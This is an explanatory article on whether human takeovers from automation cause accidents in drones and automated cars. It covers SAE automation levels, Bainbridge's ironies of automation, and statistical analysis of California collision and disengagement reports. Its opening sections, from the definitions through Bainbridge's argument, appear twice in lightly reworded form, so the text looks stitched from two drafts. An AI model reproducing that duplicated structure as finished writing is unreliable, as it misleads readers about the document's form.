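# Accidents after a human takes over from automation in drones and automated vehicles

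## What a handover is and why it might cause accidents

A handover is any transfer of control over a vehicle. Control may pass from a machine to a person, or from one person to another, as when a drone crew passes its aircraft to colleagues at a second control station. A takeover is a handover in which a person takes control from an automated system, either by choice or because the system requested it. Engineers who work on automated cars also use the term disengagement for the moment the driving system stops controlling the vehicle. The driver can trigger a disengagement by braking, steering or pressing a button, and the software can trigger one when it reaches the limits of what it can handle.

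Most takeovers end without incident, but in California's test fleets, for example, some reported collisions came shortly after a disengagement. Such patterns can prompt the strong claim that human intervention, rather than automation, is a major source of incidents in drones and automated vehicles. A milder version is familiar from military automation. In Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre calls it unreasonable to expect a person to do nothing 99 per cent of the time and then leap in. On that view, the person may well make the last mistake, but the designer created the conditions for it.

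### Two readings of the claim

An accident that follows a takeover can be explained in two ways. The causal explanation is that the person's input led to an accident that the automation would have avoided or made less harmful. Alternatively, the two events may have a common cause, in which a situation that was already dangerous led someone to take over, or the automation to hand back control, and the vehicle crashed anyway. An accident report that records only "driver took over, collision followed" is consistent with both explanations.

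The second reading is that people rarely take over at random. In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) remarked that when somebody has to take over from an automatic system, something is probably wrong already.

Recordings from ordinary roads show how hard it is to separate the effects of a handover from those of the situation that prompted it. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) selected about 6,200 clips of drivers taking over from systems that steer and control speed. In each clip, the driver was holding the lane or following another car, with no planned turn or stop. In about two thirds of the clips where drivers braked or steered, they had begun to do so before the system disengaged. In almost four out of five cases where the car was still closing on the one ahead at disengagement,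 the lowest time-to-collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before.

When drivers braked, the average margin reached its lowest point a little over a second after the disengagement. That timing alone doesn't show that drivers made things worse, because a car that is closing on another keeps closing until the brakes take effect. The pattern fits both a competent driver rescuing a bad situation and a slow driver spoiling a manageable one, and the recordings can't show what the system would have done if left alone. If drivers often act before the system disengages, the disengagement logged in an accident record is also a poor guide to who was doing what at a given instant.

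To judge whether a takeover caused an accident, an investigator needs to estimate what would have happened without it. One method is a counterfactual simulation, which reconstructs the event with the automation left in control. Another is to stage the same hazard many times in a driving simulator and vary how, or how late, people take over. Reconstructing recorded accidents can't show how often takeovers prevent crashes, because a takeover that prevents one usually leaves no accident report.

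Both readings can also be true of the same accident. A person may be right to take over in response to a real danger and still turn what would have been a near miss into a collision.

### Who controls what

What a person has to do in a takeover depends on what they were doing beforehand. For road vehicles, the usual terms come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels.

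| Level | Name in the standard | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who responds when the system reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who stands ready |
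| 4 | High driving automation | System, in set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

The standard uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1, but people commonly use it for Level 2 as well, where most of the difficulty arises. A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, but it can recognise only some of what happens on a road. The driver has to notice the rest and may get no warning. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, summarises the rule: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

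At Level 3, conditional automation, the driver may stop watching. The system does all the driving in set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and issues a takeover request when those conditions are about to end or a part fails. It then keeps driving for at least several seconds. The driver must still be receptive to the request, which SAE International compares to hearing a telephone ring without having watched it. Because the levels describe the driver's duties, a Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep is still responsible for responding under the standard's definitions.

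At Level 4, driverless operation, nobody has to respond. If the system meets something it cannot handle, it carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling onto the shoulder and stopping. A Level 4 car may still have a steering wheel, but the standard allows its system to delay giving up control, for example in a tight curve. It also allows manufacturers to rule out human takeovers entirely, to reduce crash risk. The standard thus already reflects the possibility that a takeover is the more dangerous option.

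A test driver supervising a Level 4 car does much the same job as the driver of a Level 2 car. The car is still Level 4 because the level depends on what the system is designed to do. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) reports that the state at that time required a trained human driver behind the wheel throughout testing on public roads, whatever the car's level of automation. Test drivers also have a reason to intervene early that private owners lack, because their job is to prevent accidents with an unproven system.

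SAE's levels do not cover aircraft. A remote pilot sits at a control station on the ground, watches screens, and sends commands to the drone over a radio or satellite link. How much the pilot does varies between drones. Breaking Defense describes the American Predator and Reaper as essentially remote-control aircraft that need constant human input, whereas other drones follow a programmed route and land themselves while the pilot watches. Because the pilot is not on board, the pilot lacks the cues that a driver gets through the seat and the steering wheel.

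Large drones also have a kind of handover that cars do not. One crew may launch the aircraft and then pass it to a second crew at another station, or a pilot may move to a different console within the same station. Such a transfer changes which set of levers controls the aircraft, and it need not involve automation giving up any control. The person who takes over needs to know both what the drone is doing and how those levers are set.

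### How a takeover can go wrong

Mode confusion means that a person believes the system is in a different operating state from the one it is in. Suppose a driver nudges the wheel to avoid a pothole, which switches off the automatic steering but leaves the speed control on. She doesn't realise that she has taken over the steering, so she lets go of the wheel again and the car drifts towards the verge.

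In a late takeover, the person understands the situation but starts with too little time left. For example, a Level 3 car might request a takeover three seconds before it reaches a blocked lane. The driver spends two seconds putting down a cup and finding the obstacle, and one second of braking is not enough. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) gives the standard terms. The time budget is the time between the system's request and its disengagement. The takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers commonly detect as a turn of the wheel beyond two degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond a tenth of its travel. If there is no request, takeover time is measured from when the hazard becomes visible. Average takeover times range from under a second to almost twenty seconds across studies,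 so a fixed budget will be too short for some drivers. But if the budget is very long, a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat the early request as a false alarm.

An unnecessary intervention is a takeover in a situation that the automation would have handled safely. For example, a test driver might notice a cyclist after the car has already begun to slow for him, then swerve and hit a car in the next lane that the software was keeping clear of. In this mechanism, the takeover itself causes the accident. It is also the hardest mechanism to establish, because doing so requires knowing what the software would have done. There is little research on it, too. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) reports that studies have mostly examined takeovers that the system requests and have neglected those that drivers start themselves.

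A more mechanical cause is a control-position mismatch, in which a lever, stick or switch is in the wrong position for what the vehicle needs at the handover. For example, a crew might transfer a cruising drone to a second station where someone left the throttle lever at idle after a ground check. The engine would drop to idle when control transferred, even if the new pilot was alert, rested and skilled and had not yet touched anything.

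Late takeover best fits the common-cause explanation, because the danger existed before the handover and the person failed to remove it. In a control-position mismatch, by contrast, the handover itself creates the danger. Mode confusion can fit either description, depending on whether the vehicle was already in danger before the person misread its state.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge gave the best-known explanation of why people would be expected to perform badly at such moments. She wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Her paper is an argument supported by a handful of studies rather than an analysis of accidents.

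The designer regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate," an arbitrary collection that includes the rare and difficult cases. Igor Cherepinsky, who ran autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, gave Breaking Defense a similar account from the designer's side: "when we don't know how to do something, we just hand the control back."

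The operator's job now has two parts, watching the automation and taking over if it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without use. Operators first lose the fine judgement of how hard to act and when. Bainbridge contrasts an experienced operator, who moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, with a novice, who makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent months watching may have become a novice again. On taking over, he may set the process swinging and then struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from his own corrections. Having to undo those corrections adds to his workload.

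A person taking over also needs to know what is going on. Someone in active control keeps an up-to-date mental picture of the process, made up of predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. That picture "takes time to build up", and Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire it. Someone who must act at once has to rely on minimal information.

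An operator watching the automation can lose track of what it is doing, because people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, which can lead to late takeovers. If the computer decides faster and on more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge does not discuss unnecessary interventions as such, but this limit would produce them, because a person may override a correct manoeuvre that looks wrong.

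Finally, operators tend to take over when the process is already going wrong and needs unusual actions. They then need to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has eroded their skills and the emergency has added to their workload.

If the argument holds for vehicles, control would be worst immediately after a takeover and improve as the person regains an understanding of the situation. At first, they would steer and brake too much, too little or at the wrong time, and then have to make further corrections. The effect would be stronger after a long spell of passive watching and when the takeover comes as a surprise. A planned takeover, with time to look around first, would go much better. Bainbridge did not think a manual response could work for failures that unfold within a few seconds, so she wanted a reliable automatic one. Where that was impossible and the consequences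 of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

How far this carries over is uncertain. Someone who uses Level 2 on the motorway and drives by hand in town gets plenty of practice, so I expect loss of skill to matter less for them than loss of awareness, which can happen within minutes.

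## What a handover is and why it might cause accidents

A handover is any transfer of control over a vehicle. Control may pass from a machine to a person, or from one person to another, as when a drone crew passes its aircraft to colleagues at a second control station. A takeover is a handover in which a person takes control from an automated system, either by choice or because the system requested it. Engineers who work on automated cars also call the moment when the driving system stops controlling the vehicle a disengagement. The driver can trigger a disengagement by braking, steering or pressing a button, and the software can trigger one when it reaches its limits.

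Most takeovers end without incident, but in California's test fleets, for example, some of the reported collisions came shortly after a disengagement. Such patterns might suggest that human intervention, rather than automation, is a major source of incidents in drones and automated vehicles. Writers on military automation have made a milder claim. In Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre calls it unreasonable to expect a person to do nothing 99 per cent of the time and then leap in. On that view, although the person may well make the last mistake, the designer created the conditions for it.

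### Two readings of the claim

On the causal explanation, the person's input causes an accident that the automation would have avoided, or makes it worse than it would have been. On the common-cause explanation, a dangerous situation leads to both the takeover and the accident. The vehicle was already in danger when somebody noticed or the automation handed over control, and the takeover didn't prevent the crash. An accident report that records only "driver took over, collision followed" is consistent with both explanations.

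The idea that the same problem may cause both the handover and the accident is an old one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge remarked in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that when somebody has to take over from an automatic system, something is probably wrong already.

Recordings from ordinary roads show how hard it is to separate the two. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines about 6,200 clips of drivers taking over from systems that steer and control speed. In every clip the driver was holding the lane or following another car, with no planned turn or lane change. Of the drivers who braked or steered, about two thirds had begun to do so before the system disengaged. In almost four out of five cases where the car was still closing on the one ahead at disengagement, the lowest time-to-collision (the gap divided by the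 closing speed) was lower in the five seconds afterwards than in the five seconds before.

When drivers braked, the average margin reached its lowest point a little over a second after the disengagement. A car that is closing on another keeps closing until the brakes take effect, so the margin could shrink at first even if a competent driver was rescuing a bad situation. It could also shrink because a slow driver made a manageable situation worse, and the recordings don't show what the system would have done on its own. If drivers often act before the system disengages, the disengagement time logged in accident records is also a poor guide to what the driver and the system were each doing at a given moment.

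To choose between the readings, an investigator needs to estimate what would have happened without the takeover. One way is a counterfactual simulation, which reconstructs the event but leaves the automation in control. Another is to stage the same hazard many times in a driving simulator and vary how, or how late, people take over. Accident records omit most takeovers that prevented a crash, because these usually leave no accident report, and reconstructing the recorded accidents can't fill that gap.

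Both readings can be true of the same event. The danger may be real and the takeover reasonable, but the person may still turn a near miss into a collision.

### Who controls what

What a person has to do in a takeover depends on what they were doing beforehand. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels and provides the usual vocabulary for road vehicles.

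| Level | Name in the standard | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who responds when the system reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System, in set conditions | System | A person who stands ready |
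| 4 | High driving automation | System, in set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

The standard reserves the term "driver assistance" for Level 1, but people commonly use it for Level 2 as well. A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, but it can recognise only some of what happens on the road. The driver has to notice the rest, and the system may give no warning. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, states, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

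At Level 3 (conditional automation), the driver may stop watching the road. The system does all the driving in set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and issues a takeover request when those conditions are about to end or a part fails. It then keeps driving for at least several seconds. The driver doesn't have to monitor the system but must be receptive to the request, which SAE International compares to hearing a telephone ring without having been watching it. The standard defines levels by the driver's duties rather than behaviour, so a Level 3 driver who has fallen asleep is still the person who has to respond.

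At Level 4, driverless operation, nobody has to respond when the system meets something it cannot handle. The system carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling onto the shoulder and stopping. A Level 4 car may still have a steering wheel, but the standard allows its system to delay giving up control, for example in a tight curve, and allows manufacturers to rule out a human takeover altogether to reduce crash risk. The standard therefore already allows for the possibility that a takeover can be more dangerous than leaving the system in control.

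When a company tests a Level 4 car that is still in development, a trained driver sits behind the wheel to supervise it. The driver's job is much like that of a Level 2 driver, but the car is still classed as Level 4 because the level depends on what the car is designed to do. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) reports that the state at that time required a trained human driver behind the wheel throughout testing on public roads, whatever the car's level of automation. A test driver has more reason than a private owner to intervene early, because the job is to stop an unproven system from hurting anyone.

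SAE's levels do not cover aircraft. A remote pilot works at a control station, usually on the ground, with screens instead of a windscreen, and sends commands to the drone over a radio or satellite link. Breaking Defense describes the American Predator and Reaper as essentially remote-control aircraft that need constant human input, whereas other drones follow a programmed route and land themselves while the pilot watches. The pilot is not on board and so lacks the cues that a driver gets through the seat and the steering wheel.

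Large drones also have a kind of handover that ordinary cars do not. One crew may launch the aircraft and then pass it to a second crew at another station, or a pilot may move to a different console within the same station. Such a transfer switches control of the aircraft from one set of levers to another, and need not involve automation giving up control. The person taking over needs to know both what the drone is doing and how the new levers are set.

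### How a takeover can go wrong

Mode confusion means that a person believes the system is in a different operating state from its actual one. For example, a driver might nudge the wheel to avoid a pothole, which switches off the automatic steering but leaves the speed control on. If she doesn't realise that she has taken over the steering, she may let go of the wheel and let the car drift towards the verge.

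A late takeover begins when too little time is left to avoid the accident. A Level 3 car might request a takeover three seconds before it reaches a blocked lane. If the driver takes two seconds to put down a cup and find the obstacle, the remaining second is not enough time to brake. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) gives the standard terms for this. The time budget is the time between the system's request and its disengagement. The takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers commonly detect as a turn of the wheel beyond two degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond a tenth of its travel. If there is no request, the takeover time is measured from when the hazard becomes visible. Average takeover times range from under a second to almost twenty seconds across studies, so a fixed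 budget will be too short for some drivers. If the budget is very long, however, a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat the early request as a false alarm.

An unnecessary intervention is a takeover in a situation that the automation would have handled safely. Suppose a test car has already begun to slow for a cyclist when its test driver notices him. She swerves and hits a car in the next lane that the software was keeping clear of. By definition, the takeover causes this kind of accident, but this is also the hardest kind to establish because it requires knowing what the software would have done. Research on these interventions is also limited. According to *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024), studies have mostly examined takeovers that the system requests and have neglected those that drivers start themselves.

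A control-position mismatch is more mechanical. At the handover, a lever, stick or switch is set for a different state from the one the vehicle needs. For example, suppose a crew passes control of a cruising drone to a second station where somebody left the throttle lever at idle after a ground check. The engine drops to idle before the new pilot has touched anything, however alert, rested and skilled that pilot may be.

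Late takeover fits the common-cause explanation best, because the danger existed before the handover and the person failed to remove it. In a control-position mismatch, the handover itself creates the danger. Mode confusion can fit either explanation, depending on whether the vehicle was already in danger when the person misread its state.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge gave the classic explanation of why people would be expected to perform badly when they take over from automation. She wrote about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Her paper argues from a handful of studies and does not analyze accidents.

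A designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate." These tasks are an arbitrary collection that includes the rare and difficult cases. Igor Cherepinsky, who directed autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, gave Breaking Defense much the same account from the designer's side: "when we don't know how to do something, we just hand the control back."

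The operator's job now has two parts, watching the automation and taking over if it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without use, particularly the judgement of how hard to act and when. Bainbridge contrasts an experienced operator, who moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions, with a novice, who makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may have become a novice again. When he takes over, he may make the process swing and then struggle to tell whether a fault in the plant or his own misjudged action is the cause. He also has more work to do because he must correct his own corrections.

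Taking over also requires knowing what is going on. A person in active control keeps an up-to-date mental picture of the process, made up of predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. Bainbridge notes that this picture "takes time to build up," and that operators who controlled plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to form it. Someone who has to take over at once must act on minimal information.

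Careful watching cannot be relied on to preserve a person's picture of the situation, because even motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, which makes late takeovers more likely. If the computer decides faster and on more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge does not discuss unnecessary interventions as such, but that limit would produce them, because a person may override a correct manoeuvre that looks wrong.

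Finally, the takeover tends to come when the process is already going wrong and needs unusual actions. The operator should then be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation has reduced their skill and the emergency has added to their workload.

If this argument holds for vehicles, control should be worst immediately after a takeover and improve as the person regains an understanding of the situation. Steering and braking inputs should be too large, too small or badly timed, and need further corrections. The effect should be stronger after a long spell of passive watching and when the takeover comes as a surprise. A planned takeover, with time to look around first, should go much better. Bainbridge did not think a manual response was workable for failures that unfold within a few seconds. She wanted a reliable automatic response, and where that was impossible and the consequences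 of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

How far this applies to drivers and remote pilots is uncertain. Someone who uses Level 2 on the motorway and drives by hand in town gets plenty of practice, so losing skill probably matters less for them than losing awareness, which can happen within minutes. A remote pilot who has only ever supervised automatic landings may never have learned to land manually. The general pattern still has supporters. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) repeats it as the "lumberjack analogy", in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens the human response to failure, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to people who oversee software agents.

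*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to the habit of treating human variability as a liability to engineer away, and argues that few of the usual safety measures would work without people who adapt. Bainbridge's argument is compatible with this. Bainbridge predicts that people will take over badly, but does not address whether the automation would have done any better in the same seconds.

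## Collisions after disengagement in California's test fleets

Most research on how often a collision follows a disengagement uses data from California. Since 2014, companies that test automated cars on the state's public roads have had to report collisions and disengagements to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The two are reported separately, and neither report records what the software would have done if the driver had left it in control.

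### What companies have to report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* gives companies with a testing permit 10 days to report any collision on a public road that damaged property or injured or killed someone. The rule sets no minimum for damage, so a scraped mirror counts. The company writes the report itself. In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say the form has tick boxes and a written account of the crash, and that a company representative certifies it under penalty of perjury. The company may also attach a police report.

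Disengagement reports are annual and cover 1 December to 30 November. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a deactivation of the autonomous mode as a disengagement only if the technology failed or safe operation required the driver to take over. A test driver switching the system off to park at the depot does not count.

In practice, it is unclear which disengagements had to be reported. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules describes the old reporting duty as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions", which is broader than the wording of the rule. Companies have also applied the rule differently. According to 4brad's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, "Different teams report different things."

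Disengagement totals depend heavily on a few companies. Apple and Uber accounted for 92% of the 159,870 disengagements that companies reported up to 2018, according to *Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023). A company's disengagement rate can also change for reasons unrelated to its software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that drivers may take over less often because they have come to trust the car.

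### Collisions by driving mode

Pokorny and Høye (2022), in *Descriptive analysis of reports on autonomous vehicle collisions in California*, sorted 208 collisions from January 2021 to June 2022 by who was driving. They also picked out collisions with vulnerable road users, meaning people outside cars such as cyclists, pedestrians and e-scooter riders (they include motorcyclists too). Their percentages correspond to these counts:

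| Driving mode | With vulnerable road users | Other collisions | All collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 4 | 89 | 93 (45%) |
| Manual | 9 | 77 | 86 (41%) |
| Right after a disengagement | 7 | 22 | 29 (14%) |
| Total | 20 | 188 | 208 |

A person was in control in 55% of the collisions (the second and third rows combined), but only the 29 in the third row came shortly after a takeover. Those in the second row happened during ordinary manual driving, so they aren't relevant to whether takeovers cause accidents. Even if takeovers caused all 29, they would explain only about one collision in seven.

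That upper limit is approximate, because Pokorny and Høye do not say how many seconds "right after" covers. The reports can also be unclear about whether the human or the automation was driving. Das and colleagues (2020), whose earlier study Pokorny and Høye summarise, concluded that the written accounts were not sufficient to determine the driving mode.

Three other studies in that summary linked 9%, 10% and 12% of collisions to a disengagement, in samples of 115 to 138. They all used reports from 2014 to 2018 or 2019, so they must have counted many of the same collisions, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent samples would be. In Pokorny and Høye's own data, the share fell from 19% in 2021 (22 of 117 collisions) to 8% in the first half of 2022 (7 of 91).

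The collisions also differ in type. About two thirds of those in autonomous mode were rear-end collisions, typically with another vehicle hitting the test car at an intersection. Pokorny and Høye suggest that this often happens because the automated car brakes abruptly when the light turns yellow and the driver behind expects it to keep going. The typical collision after a disengagement was a sideswipe or an angled impact between intersections, where the test driver had taken over "to solve a critical traffic situation". If the companies' accounts are right, the danger usually arose before the driver took over.

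Few of the collisions were serious. Of the 208, 24 injured someone, and 22 of those caused only minor injuries.

Pokorny and Høye also used the written accounts to judge who was at fault. In autonomous mode, the odds that the test car was at fault were 78% lower than in the other modes, with a 95% confidence interval from 91% to 46% lower. After a disengagement, the odds were an estimated 31% lower than in manual driving, but the interval ran from 75% lower to 92% higher, so the data are compatible with test drivers being much better or much worse than usual just after a takeover. Pokorny and Høye warn that these judgements may favour the test cars because the companies wrote the accounts.

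Fault is a poor measure of cause. A car that stops abruptly at a yellow light is legally blameless when someone hits it from behind, although its braking contributed to the crash. The same would be true of a test driver who took over and braked hard for no good reason. So the low fault rate in autonomous mode doesn't rule out that the software contributed to crashes, and an equally low rate after disengagements wouldn't have ruled it out for the drivers.

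### The excess of cyclists and pedestrians

Seven of the 20 collisions with vulnerable road users followed a disengagement, compared with 22 of the other 188 collisions. Pokorny and Høye compared the two groups using an odds ratio.

The odds in a group are the number of collisions that followed a disengagement divided by the number that did not. The odds are 7/13, or 0.54, for collisions involving vulnerable road users and 22/166, or 0.13, for the other collisions. The ratio is about 4.1, which Pokorny and Høye report as an increase of 306%.

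The confidence interval is very wide, from 46% to 1,028% higher odds, almost entirely because the counts are small. The standard error of the logarithm of an odds ratio is the square root of the sum of one over each count, here 1/7 + 1/13 + 1/22 + 1/166, which gives about 0.52. Multiplying and dividing 4.1 by e^(1.96 × 0.52) gives limits of about 1.5 and 11.3. Recoding two of the seven disengagement cases as manual driving would lower the ratio to about 2.5, and the interval would then include 1, meaning no difference.

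The comparison also includes collisions during manual driving, when there was no automation to take over from. Excluding them leaves collisions in which the software was driving at or just before the impact. A driver had taken over in 7 of the 11 such collisions with vulnerable road users and in 22 of the 111 other collisions. The odds ratio rises to about 7, with an interval from roughly 2 to 26.

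The association is probably real, but it compares collisions with other collisions, so it does not mean that a takeover makes hitting a cyclist four (or seven) times as likely. The association could arise even if takeovers do not cause collisions, because drivers are more likely to respond to danger ahead than behind. A test driver who sees a cyclist crossing ahead will naturally grab the wheel or brake. When someone drives into the back of a test car standing at a light, the test driver has no reason to take over and usually no time. Rear-end collisions dominate the autonomous-mode group, so that group would contain few takeovers even if every takeover were perfectly executed.

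According to the companies, the vulnerable road user was at fault in 16 of the 20 cases, and there was no information on fault in the other four. This fits the same explanation, that somebody rides unexpectedly into the car's path and the driver reacts too late, but the software might still have reacted sooner.

### A collision rate for 2021

Shares of collisions don't show how dangerous the seconds after a takeover are, because they don't account for how long cars spent in each driving state. California does not publish those times, but collision rates can be roughly calculated for 2021.

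Pokorny and Høye's percentages for that year correspond to 45 collisions in autonomous mode and 22 after a disengagement. They report that the eight companies with collisions drove 6.06 million kilometres, or about 3.8 million miles. This appears to be autonomous distance only, because Pandaily's *Chinese Auto Firms Shine in California DMV’s Autonomous Driving Reports* (2022) gives a total of about 4.1 million autonomous miles for all companies. If so, their headline rate of 19.3 collisions per million kilometres overstates the software's collision rate, because it includes 50 collisions from manual driving but leaves out the manual kilometres. The rate for autonomous mode alone would be 7.4.

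TechYes' *California autonomous cars miles disengagement waymo cruise 2021* lists 292 disengagements for Waymo, 662 for Apple and 20 for Zoox. Cruise drove 876,000 miles and averaged 41,700 miles per disengagement, according to the research firm IDTechEx, which implies 21 disengagements. Together, these four of the eight companies had 995.

The other four were Argo, WeRide, Pony.ai and Lyft. The first three drove more miles per disengagement than Waymo, so if they drove all of the roughly 400,000 remaining miles, they would add at most about 50 disengagements. Lyft's number is a guess, and a round total of 1,100 allows for it.

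The calculation then needs these assumptions:

- Each disengagement opens a 10-second window in which a collision counts as following it.
- All 22 collisions fell inside such a window, and the company had reported the disengagement concerned.
- Cars in autonomous mode averaged 30 km/h, including time spent at traffic lights.
- The disengagement year, which starts in December, is close enough to the calendar year that Pokorny and Høye used.

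| | Within 10 seconds of a disengagement | In autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 22 | 45 |
| Time | 1,100 × 10 seconds, or 3.1 hours | 6.06 million km at 30 km/h, or 202,000 hours |
| Collisions per hour | 7.2 | 0.00022 |

On these figures, the collision rate in the 10 seconds after a disengagement was about 32,000 times the rate in autonomous mode. The exact number means little, since halving the assumed speed doubles it. The second assumption matters more, because a collision could follow a routine deactivation that the company had no duty to report. The calculation would then include the collision but omit thousands of harmless deactivations of the same kind, which would make the rate after disengagement too high. Even with ten times as many disengagements and a one-minute window, the ratio would be about 540.

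About one reported disengagement in 50 preceded a collision. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an older analysis, using data up to January 2017, that found one accident per 178 disengagements. The difference doesn't show that takeovers became more dangerous, because reporting habits can greatly change the number of disengagements. In 2021, Apple drove about 0.4% of the eight companies' distance but reported around 60% of their disengagements. Waymo averaged about 29,900 miles per disengagement in the 2020 period, according to The Robot Report, and about 8,000 a year later.

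### Why the ratio does not show that takeovers cause collisions

Test drivers take over when they think something is about to go wrong, so the 10 seconds after a disengagement are among the most dangerous moments in the year's driving. Because of this selection problem, the collision rate in those seconds would be very high whatever the drivers did.

An invented example shows how misleading the ratio can be. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 hours in autonomous mode and meets 1,000 dangerous situations. Without any takeovers, the cars would crash in 4% of them, or 40 times. Test drivers take over in 900 of the situations and halve the risk, which prevents 18 crashes and leaves 18 that happen after a takeover. Another 4 crashes happen in the 100 situations where nobody takes over.

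In the records, however, the fleet has 18 collisions in 2.5 hours of driving after a takeover and 4 in 100,000 hours of autonomous driving, so the collision rate is 180,000 times as high after a takeover. Takeovers still reduce the total number of collisions, which would rise from 22 to 40 if the drivers never took over. The higher rate is therefore not evidence that takeovers cause collisions.

If the software would instead have crashed in only 1% of the dangerous situations, it would have crashed 9 times in the 900 where drivers took over. The drivers still crash 18 times, so their takeovers double the risk. The collision reports would again show 18 collisions after a disengagement, with one in autonomous mode instead of four. An analyst could not tell from these reports that the takeovers now increased the risk of a crash instead of reducing it.

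A takeover can also change how a collision is classified without changing the collision. If the software drives into a situation where a crash is unavoidable and the driver brakes half a second before impact, the crash moves from the autonomous group to the disengagement group. A fleet with very alert drivers would then have more collisions after disengagement than one with inattentive drivers.

The net effect of human intervention is the number of collisions that takeovers prevented minus the number they caused. Measuring it would require simulating what would have happened without each takeover, including takeovers that ended without a collision.

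*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists the contacts Waymo's cars had over 6.1 million miles, along with those that simulation predicted would have happened if the driver had not disengaged. The simulated contacts are an estimate of the collisions that takeovers prevented. Waymo started from every disengagement, including those outside California's narrower definition. Finding the collisions that takeovers caused would also require simulating the real contacts that followed a disengagement as if the driver had not taken over, as Waymo did for a 2018 collision with a motorcycle.

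Without simulation, the next best option would be to match collisions and near misses by how dangerous the situation was. For example, among cars approaching a cyclist at the same speed from the same distance, an analyst could compare those whose driver took over with those whose driver did not. This requires speeds and positions, which California's collision reports mostly lack.

### Newer reports and cars without drivers

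Alam and colleagues examined a much larger set, 970 California collision reports dated from October 2014 to March 2026. They used a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to answer 25 fixed questions about each report. The test car's speed and lane were each missing in 76% of cases. The other party's speed was missing in 88% and its lane in 78%. Some of these gaps may come from the method, because they instructed the model to leave an answer blank if its confidence was below 50%.

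Alam and colleagues also classified the information about vehicle movements as inconsistent in 686 reports, or 71%. They attributed 515 of these cases to either a conflict within the report or an error in their own software, without separating the two. Takeovers cannot be matched by how dangerous they were when three quarters of the reports give no speed and most have inconsistent movement information.

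The extraction also seems to have missed some collisions involving people outside cars. It placed only 17 of the 970 reports in the category for vulnerable road users. Pokorny and Høye found 20 such collisions in 18 months of the same period, and Kutela and colleagues (2022) found 35 for 2017 to 2020, including those in which the person was only indirectly involved. Definitions may explain some of the gap, because Pokorny and Høye included motorcyclists and e-scooter riders. The extraction may have classified these as vehicles, the category it gave the other party in 93% of cases. Pokorny and Høye's count is also slightly inconsistent, with a total of 20 but yearly figures of 8 and 13, which add up to 21. Still, 17 in more than eleven years is hard to believe. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully checked the results against reports coded by hand.

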